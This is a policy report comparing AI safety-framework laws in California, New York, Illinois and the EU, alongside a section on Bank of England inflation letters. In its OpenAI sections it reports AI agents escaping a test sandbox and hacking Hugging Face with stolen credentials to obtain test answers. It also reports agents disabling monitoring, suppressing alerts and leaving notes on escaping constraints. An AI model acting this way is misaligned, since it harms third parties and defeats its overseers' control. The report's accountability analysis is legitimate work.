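New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed a required annual independent audit of compliance, with a redacted report for the public, as well as protections for employees who raised safety concerns and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Removing the audit mattered most for breaches, because an auditor could have found lapses that the developer had missed or hidden.

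As amended, New York's law is close to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, uses the same words for the duty to comply, the 30-day justification, the ban on false statements, the good-faith exception and the redactions. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A regulator could use the words "in detail" to challenge a framework that promises almost nothing.

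The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of the framework.

A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, and it "may consider" "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of frameworks. Breach reports are not among them, but the list is explicitly open-ended.

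The office could therefore try to require breach reports without a new statute. A developer might object that the power to consider requirements does not include the power to impose them, or that legislators would have written breach reports into the Act if they had wanted them. I am not confident in either objection, and Cooley describes the rule-making authority as broad. California's law gives its agency no similar power.

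The office could also plausibly receive these explanations. Large developers must register with it, pay a share of its costs and name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving its inquiries. However, the Act does not expressly require developers to answer them. A separate bill in the New York State Senate proposes third-party verification that developers comply with their frameworks, which would restore part of what the amendments removed.

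### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. It is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a framework "Beginning January 1, 2028". Two law firms, Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), also give 2028 for both the framework duty and the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives January 2027 for most of the law and 2028 only for the audits, which is wrong for the framework duty.

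The clauses on justifications, false statements and penalties have no starting date of their own, so a developer that already has a framework might arguably be subject to them from January 2027. This probably matters little in practice, since California already imposes almost identical duties.

Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's entire section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its framework. This requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must describe any material deviations, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the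 state's emergency management agency.

This audit requirement is the only provision in the three state laws that should regularly produce a public explanation of a breach. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can set conditions, such as making the auditor read the material on its premises or restricting note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

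The audit has several weaknesses as a way to make developers explain breaches. It is slow because the Act sets no deadline for finishing the report. If Larkfield skipped its laboratory test in March 2028, the public might not read about it until 2029. The explanation comes from the auditor, so Larkfield's managers never have to give a reason themselves. They also don't have to accept the recommendations or publish a remediation plan. The auditor has to report only material deviations, and people can disagree about which deviations are material. Anthropic's tests that were three days late in 2024 would probably not qualify, while its failure to use standard techniques for getting a model's best performance probably should.

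Officials may not see much more than the public does. The Illinois Act gives the Attorney General and the agency access to the audit report on request, but "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but did not specify how.

The maximum penalties match New York's, and failing to commission the audit is itself a violation. A developer that commissions the audit meets that duty even if the report is damning, but the report could help the Attorney General prove that the developer failed to follow its framework.

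### The European code asks for reasons, but in private

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show developers how to do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

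Companies have a good reason to sign the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company that adheres to the code complies with the Act. But according to the code itself, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does.

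The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is stricter on revisions than the American laws in one respect. It requires a changelog for any update to a framework, even a minor one, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days.

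A signatory must carry out a "Framework assessment" at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence to the Framework" since the previous one, and identify any measures needed to ensure continued adherence. If the breaches or the missing measures create a risk of future non-adherence, the signatory must make a remediation plan.

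So signatories must record their breaches and the reasons for them. This is closer to the proposed duty than anything in the American laws, because the company itself must explain every breach, not only the material ones. The plan needs no dates, though, and a company that considers a lapse a one-off may decide it needs no plan at all.

The code's main weakness is in who sees the account of a breach. It requires signatories to send the AI Office their frameworks and updates, but not their framework assessments. On request, they must show the Office the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk management. The Office could probably obtain an assessment this way, and nothing obvious prevents it from asking every signatory for one each year. If it does not ask, the account of a breach may never leave the company.

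The public is entitled to even less information. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive material removed, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. This requirement does not cover the framework assessment. A European reader might therefore see a shortened framework without the reasons for the latest revision, and would have no right to learn that the company had breached the previous version.

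By contrast, the code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to include what they have done or intend to do in response. Samwald and colleagues add that such a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but they say nothing similar about recorded breaches. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep that part of the assessment short, since the Commission could later ask to read it.

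The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are far larger than the American penalties, but they punish violations of the Act. A developer that breaches its own framework does not automatically violate the Act, whereas in California the breach itself is an offence under SB 53.

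### Washington could still override the states

Congress could preempt, or override, the American half of this system with a federal law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets state laws related to AI development, which would seem to include rules on safety frameworks.

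The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. For now, California's law remains in force, and developers still have to prepare for the other two.

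If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would lose their only legal duty to publish reasons for revising a framework. The Illinois audits might never begin. The European code would remain, but most of the documents it requires are for the AI Office.

### Four versions of the duty

Together, the four laws and codes contain nearly every part of a duty to explain, but none requires a developer to publish both its own reasons for a breach and a dated remediation plan.

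| Law | Reason for revision | Report of breach | Remediation plan | Public or confidential | Verifier | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Within 30 days of a material change | None | None | Reasons public; incident and employee reports confidential | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Within 30 days of a material change | None, but the new office might add one by rule | None | Reasons public; incident reports confidential | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
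| Illinois, 2026 Act (framework and audits from January 2028) | Within 30 days of a material change | In the annual audit, if material | None; the auditor may recommend improvements | Reasons, audit summary and redacted audit report public | Independent auditor, chosen and paid by the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | In a changelog for every update | In the company's own assessment, at least every 12 months | Only if there is a risk of future breaches | Changelog goes to the AI Office; assessment stays with the company unless the Office asks | AI Office, on request | None under the code; fines for violating the AI Act |

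## What happened when developers were accused of breaking binding frameworks?

In 2026 a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaching a safety framework that SB 53 had made binding. OpenAI denied both accusations, and by late November no court or regulator had publicly ruled on either. The company was much more forthcoming about a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another firm's systems, although SB 53 did not require it to report that incident. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, relying mainly on laws older than SB 53.

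### GPT-5.3-Codex and a promise OpenAI called ambiguous

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level meant OpenAI thought the model might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 10 February 2026).

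OpenAI replied that it was not required to put the safeguards in place, and did not claim to have done so. According to the system card, the framework requires them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had included the statement in the system card to clarify the meaning.

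There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. A model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is dangerous mainly when a malicious person uses it, and safeguards against a disobedient model do little to stop that person. A sensible author might well have meant to require those safeguards only for models with both abilities. OpenAI also published its interpretation with the model, before the accusation made news, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was not autonomous enough to require the safeguards.

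The case against OpenAI is stronger on procedure. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, and the Midas Project argues that it should have if the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI was calling the criterion ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed nor updated its plan. OpenAI's factual claim is also weak. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, and the Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

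SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for materially changing a framework, but not for clarifying one, so it matters legally which of these OpenAI did. A company that calls its own wording ambiguous can narrow a promise in a system card, on the day it must keep that promise, without having to give reasons. OpenAI did give its interpretation, which is more than Google offered for the weaker wording in its 2025 framework, but it did not say why it had left the framework unclear until the release.

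The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public still does not know whether an official ever examined the question. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

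### The risk tiers missing from three system cards

In May 2026 OpenAI moved its legal commitments into a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes, but if the Codex dispute arose today, the Midas Project would probably have to argue from the newer document.

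The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation. In the loss-of-control category, a tier 1 model completes complex tasks less well than an expert and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

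On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published any tiers since. The company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section on any of the four categories. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53.

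OpenAI again said it was "confident" of its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document described how its practices fit the regulations. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

For cyber offence, the omission may be largely a matter of labels. A "critical" model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, which is close to the definition of tier 3, so an attentive reader could guess the tier. Readers cannot do this for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. The missing category matters in practice. One listed example of tier 2 behaviour is exploiting gaps in monitoring systems, and in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress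 alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI's lawyers could cite the framework's qualifications in the company's defence. OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". However, the framework also says, without any such qualification, that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It adds that when OpenAI decides whether to accept a remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".

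If OpenAI reviewed the tiers for Astra, SB 53 seems to require a summary of the result in the report that accompanies the release. If it did not review them, it departed from its framework, unless it considered the tiers inappropriate or impracticable for three models in a row, which it could have explained briefly. In its statements to Fortune, OpenAI did not say why the tiers were missing or whether it would add them.

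### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation after the events of July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarises the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials.

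OpenAI did not notice the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down, reported it to the FBI and published a first account on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The day before, it had disclosed a less serious incident in which another unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The announcement described a cause in some detail but was vaguer about a fix. It mentioned a need to strengthen the models' alignment, the protections around hacking tests and the monitoring of internal testing. Calvin complained that OpenAI was admitting it did not know how to prevent a repeat.

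At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff revealed that the models had coordinated with one another through message boards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. By mid-November OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

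This is close to what a duty to explain would require, except that it lacks a remediation plan with dates. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, because the victim was already talking in public and the FBI had been informed. OpenAI said almost nothing about the missing tiers, which had no victim.

#### Why SB 53 did not apply

The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, so SB 53 could have required a report only under its rule on models that deceive their developers. That rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED interprets the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not intend the models to escape. The state nevertheless said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).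 Even if the incident had been reportable, SB 53 would have required only a confidential report.

No authority has publicly said whether the attack also showed a breach of OpenAI's framework. The framework says that the environments around its frontier models "are continuously monitored", which is hard to reconcile with an attack that an outsider discovered. But that sentence comes from a passage about protecting model weights and data from theft. Elsewhere, the framework applies its risk procedures to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where they might get around oversight. The July attack fits that description fairly well, though OpenAI could answer that a model under test is not yet in use.

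### Officials ask for answers

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it was able to run them responsibly. They cited press reports of earlier warnings, including notes that one agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

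California, New York and Illinois were not among the 15 states, and the letter relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy law. It did not ask OpenAI for the documents or a public explanation. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. OpenAI's earlier commitments gave him an additional reason to be interested. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

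#### The state's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly and kept them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

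This is the closest any authority has come to accusing a frontier developer of breaking its safety promises. Yet the title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. The choice makes some sense because SB 53 binds a developer mainly to its framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law can apply to a misleading assurance in a blog post. The penalty is lower, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but a court might count far more violations. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

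OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It answered subpoenas with what the complaint calls "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, Bonta's office used its legal powers to seek an explanation and obtained an important number, but little that would help anyone understand it.

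OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. His statement does not address the complaint about the subpoenas.

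The suit came two months after Bonta's office said it was investigating, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Bonta was still discussing the suit in his newsletter on 22 November (*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International, 2026). Coverage up to that date mentions no ruling, and all of these claims remain allegations.

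Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The non-profits want to halt further development of the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with a list of incidents, including a false tip that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, and then argues that the companies cannot reliably control what they build. This argument concerns danger more than broken commitments, and a better explanation from the companies would not address it.

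### Who noticed, and what followed

| Case | Who detected it | First explanation | Cause named | Fix named | Official decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February | Midas Project | In the system card, at release | Ambiguous wording | The system card's clarification | None public |
| Missing risk tiers, June to September | Midas Project | None, only a denial about three months after the first release | No | No | None public |
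| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Five days after Hugging Face's own account | Yes | In general terms at first, more later | State said no incident report was due |
| Safety assurances, November suit | California Attorney General | Same day, as a rebuttal | No | Measures taken since July | No ruling by late November |

Outsiders raised all four cases, and all four concern OpenAI. This may reflect where people were looking as much as how the company compares with its rivals. KQED similarly suggests that other developers may have had sandbox escapes without disclosing them.

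If developers had to explain only the breaches they admitted, little would have changed in the two framework disputes, because OpenAI admitted none. A rule requiring developers to publish their interpretation of a framework when there is a serious dispute would have added little in February, because OpenAI had already published its interpretation. In September, the rule would have required OpenAI to say whether it thought the tiers were optional, and why.

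### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

The reporting gap embarrassed both the state and the company. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law.

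OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

Some observers were suspicious of the motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he said the rules might still be necessary. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Calvin welcomed the request itself, because the idea that a model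 could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

The proposal is a sensible but narrow response to what happened in July. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the escape to GitHub, unless the model had threatened someone's confidential data. It would not cover an attack mentioned in Bonta's complaint, in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, because no third party was involved. It also would not address the two framework disputes, because monitoring a model does not oblige a company to explain why it skipped a safeguard or left out a risk tier.

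OpenAI requested the changes with only days left in California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether they could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the changes did not pass.

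## How do central banks explain missed inflation targets, and has it helped?

The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer when inflation strays too far from its target, whereas OpenAI could choose whether to explain the risk tiers missing from its system cards. The letters arrive on time and usually contain forecasts that anyone can check later. It is much less clear that they have improved the Bank's decisions or kept the public's trust. Outsiders have made the sharpest criticisms of the Bank's mistakes.

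### From an inflation figure to a letter

The government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank decides how to meet it. The target is for the Consumer Prices Index (CPI) to rise by 2% over 12 months. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee pursues this mainly by setting Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences what people pay on mortgages and other loans. At least once a year, the Chancellor sends the committee a remit, a public document that restates the target and the rules for explaining a miss by letter. *Monetary Policy Remit* (Hunt, 2023) set out these rules in essentially the form that still applies.

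The governor must write a letter when inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2% target, which means above 3% or below 1%. Inflation of exactly 3.0%, as in February 2026, does not require one. The Office for National Statistics produces the figure, so neither the governor nor the Chancellor decides whether a letter is due. An error in vehicle tax data raised the April 2025 figure by 0.1 points to 3.5%, but HM Treasury (2025) noted that June that the corrected figure would still have triggered an exchange of letters.

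Hunt asked the committee to explain why inflation had missed the target, how it was responding and how long the return to target would take. He also asked for the outlook for inflation, the trade-off the committee had made between inflation and output, and how its approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

The trade-off is probably the hardest of these to write about. The Bank can usually bring inflation down faster by raising interest rates further, but firms then invest less and some people lose their jobs. A governor who expects inflation to take two years to return to target has in effect decided that a faster return would do too much harm to investment and jobs. Under the remit, the governor is expected to defend that judgement openly.

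The letter comes out with the minutes of the committee's next meeting. If the statisticians release the figure after a meeting has begun but before its minutes appear, the letter is due within seven days of the release. Under the three-month rule for further letters, the figures for April, July and October 2025 triggered letters in June, September and December.

The Chancellor then replies in public. Hunt described the reply as "confirming whether an appropriate balance has been struck", so under the remit, the Chancellor is expected to make some kind of judgement. Hunt also suggested that the governor copy each letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that questions the Bank. There is no penalty, however many letters the governor has to write.

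### What has changed since 1997

The Bank has had this duty since 1997, when Gordon Brown gave it operational independence. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the Bank inherited an inflation target of 2.5%, and Brown added the requirement to explain any deviation of one percentage point. The target was based on retail prices excluding mortgage interest. In 2003 Brown replaced it with a target of 2% on the CPI but kept the one-point margin, so the upper trigger moved from 3.5% on the old index to 3% on the new one.

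The most important change to the letters came in 2013, when Chancellor George Osborne had the governor's letter published with the minutes of the next committee meeting instead of with the inflation figure, and added the question about the trade-off. HM Treasury still defends the delay, saying it gives the committee time to form a strategy and makes for "a more meaningful exchange". That seems right, because a governor who writes on the day of the figure can describe the miss but can hardly announce a response that the committee has not yet discussed. The delay does mean the public waits a few weeks for the letter. July 2025's figure came out in August, and the letter about it followed on 18 September.

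The one-point margin, the further letter after three months and the choice of addressee have all been in place since 1997. Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026) reports that Chancellor John Healey kept them in the remit of 28 October 2026.

Hunt's remit also states, "The thresholds do not define a target range." Inflation of 2.9% is therefore still a miss, even though it doesn't require a letter. A letter is required at 3.1% because inflation is then appreciably off target, but under the remit this is not proof that the Bank did something wrong.

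### The exchange of September 2025

The governor, Andrew Bailey (2025), wrote to Chancellor Rachel Reeves on 18 September 2025, when inflation was 3.8%, 1.8 percentage points above target. He attributed about one point of this gap to services, where past wage growth was still pushing up prices, and about 0.4 points to food, as world prices for beef, cocoa and coffee had risen. He also cited water bills, the annual tax on vehicles, an increase in employers' National Insurance contributions (a payroll tax) and higher pay for workers near the minimum wage.

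The committee responded by leaving Bank Rate at 4%. Bailey wrote that this was already high enough to restrain prices, and promised only a "gradual and careful approach" to further cuts. The committee also voted to reduce its holdings of government bonds by £70 billion over the next year. Bailey expected inflation to peak at 4.0% that month and return towards 2% during 2026.

Parts of this forecast proved accurate. Three months later Bailey (2025) reported that inflation had peaked at 3.8% and fallen to 3.2% by November, partly because food price inflation had dropped unexpectedly. The committee cut Bank Rate to 3.75%. Bailey now expected inflation to be close to 2% from April 2026, partly because the government's Budget had lowered energy bills.

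Then a conflict in the Middle East restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and oil and gas prices rose sharply. Inflation was 3.3% in March, and on 30 April Bailey (2026) had to explain why it would stay high for the rest of the year. Bank staff now expected 3.3% for the third quarter, 1.4 percentage points more than they had forecast in February.

| Letter | Inflation | Main causes given | Bank Rate | Forecast | What happened |
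|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | 3.8% (August) | Services, food, regulated prices and taxes, labour costs | Held at 4% | Peak of 4.0%, then towards 2% in 2026 | Peak of 3.8%; 3.6% in October 2026 |
| 18 December 2025 | 3.2% (November) | Food, regulated prices and taxes, labour costs | Cut to 3.75% | Close to 2% from April 2026 | Energy prices rose; 3.3% in March |
| 30 April 2026 | 3.3% (March) | Energy prices after the Middle East conflict, services | Held at 3.75% | 3.3% in the third quarter; no date for 2% | 3.1% in August, 3.5% in September |

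Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) gives the outcomes for August to October 2026. The near-term forecast in the April letter was quite accurate, but the hoped-for return to target is now further off. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, announced a rise in Bank Rate to 4% and forecast inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027.

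Bailey could not have foreseen the war that made his September 2025 forecast wrong, so it would be unfair to call the forecast a broken promise. The exchange is still useful because it put the Bank's view on record with figures that anyone can now check. The Bank slightly overestimated the peak in inflation and was roughly right about why it later fell, before the war began.

The April letter gives readers less to check. Under the remit, the letter should give the period over which inflation is expected to return to target, but Bailey wrote only that this would happen "in the medium term". He referred to three scenarios for energy prices, all with higher near-term inflation than the Bank had forecast in February. Given the uncertainty, a precise date might have been misleading, but he could have given a date for each scenario.

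#### The passage that stays the same

All three letters describe how the committee makes its decisions in almost identical words. Bailey restates the remit, observes that shocks will sometimes move inflation away from target, and lists factors the committee considers, such as how persistent the shock is and what inflation people expect. This passage is boilerplate, standard wording that meets a disclosure rule without telling the reader anything specific.

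The boilerplate appears just where the governor should explain the trade-off, and none of the three letters uses that term. A reader learns that the committee tries to support growth and employment, but not how much faster inflation could have fallen in 2025 with a higher Bank Rate, or how many jobs might have been lost as a result. The remit lets Bailey refer to the Bank's much more detailed quarterly report, but the letter is supposed to be the short, public version of the argument, and it omits the most contestable step.

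The letters are specific about causes and forecasts, which come from data that change each quarter, so old text is hard to reuse. The committee's reasoning changes more slowly and can embarrass it more, so it is unsurprising that the Bank describes that reasoning in standard wording.

### A reply with few questions

Reeves answered the September letter on the day she received it. She acknowledged Bailey's reasons, noted his forecasts and stressed the government's respect for the committee's independence (HM Treasury, 2025). She came closest to a request when she reminded the Bank to keep liaising with the office that manages government debt. She did not ask why services inflation had stayed so high or say whether the committee had struck the right balance.

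The Chancellor was also in an awkward position, because some of the causes of the missed target were her own policies. She had announced the increase in employers' National Insurance in her 2024 Budget, and the government also sets vehicle tax. Her reply mentioned neither, but it did mention that inflation had passed 11% under the previous government.

The April 2026 reply followed a similar pattern. Most of it described the government's own measures, including frozen rail fares, £150 off energy bills and more than £50 million for people who heat their homes with oil (HM Treasury, 2026). Reeves wrote that the Budget measures would take 0.4 points off inflation that year, but she did not mention the later increase forecast in Bailey's December letter. Bank staff thought the Budget would lower inflation in the second quarter of 2026 but raise it by 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2027 and 2028.

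Chancellors have a respectable reason for these mild replies. Governments gave up control of monetary policy because politicians might keep interest rates low before an election. If a Chancellor told the governor that Bank Rate was too high, investors might conclude that the Bank was no longer independent. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee accepted that the government cannot challenge monetary policy decisions without compromising the Bank's independence, and argued that Parliament must therefore challenge them instead.

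So the addressee of the letter is poorly placed to question it. In Bovens's terms, the addressee is a forum that mostly declines to ask questions or pass judgement. MPs on the Treasury Committee are freer to do both, and they receive a copy. The letter probably helps them, because it commits the governor to a list of causes and a forecast before they ask their questions. That benefit depends on a committee that meets regularly, has some expertise and can call the governor back.

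### Ten years without a letter, then about 40

When the system was new, people expected the governor to write explanatory letters often. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank of England, estimated that inflation would be more than a percentage point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. The Bank cited his estimate in evidence to a Treasury Committee inquiry, as reported in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

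In fact, the first letter took ten years. It came in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%. By September 2026 the total was roughly 40, and nearly all of them had come in runs:

- 2008 to early 2012, with a break in 2009, when inflation was mostly too high
- 2015 and 2016, when it was close to zero
- 2020 and early 2021, when the pandemic pushed it below 1%
- autumn 2021 to early 2024, when it climbed above 11%
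- June 2025 onwards, with at least five exchanges by September 2026

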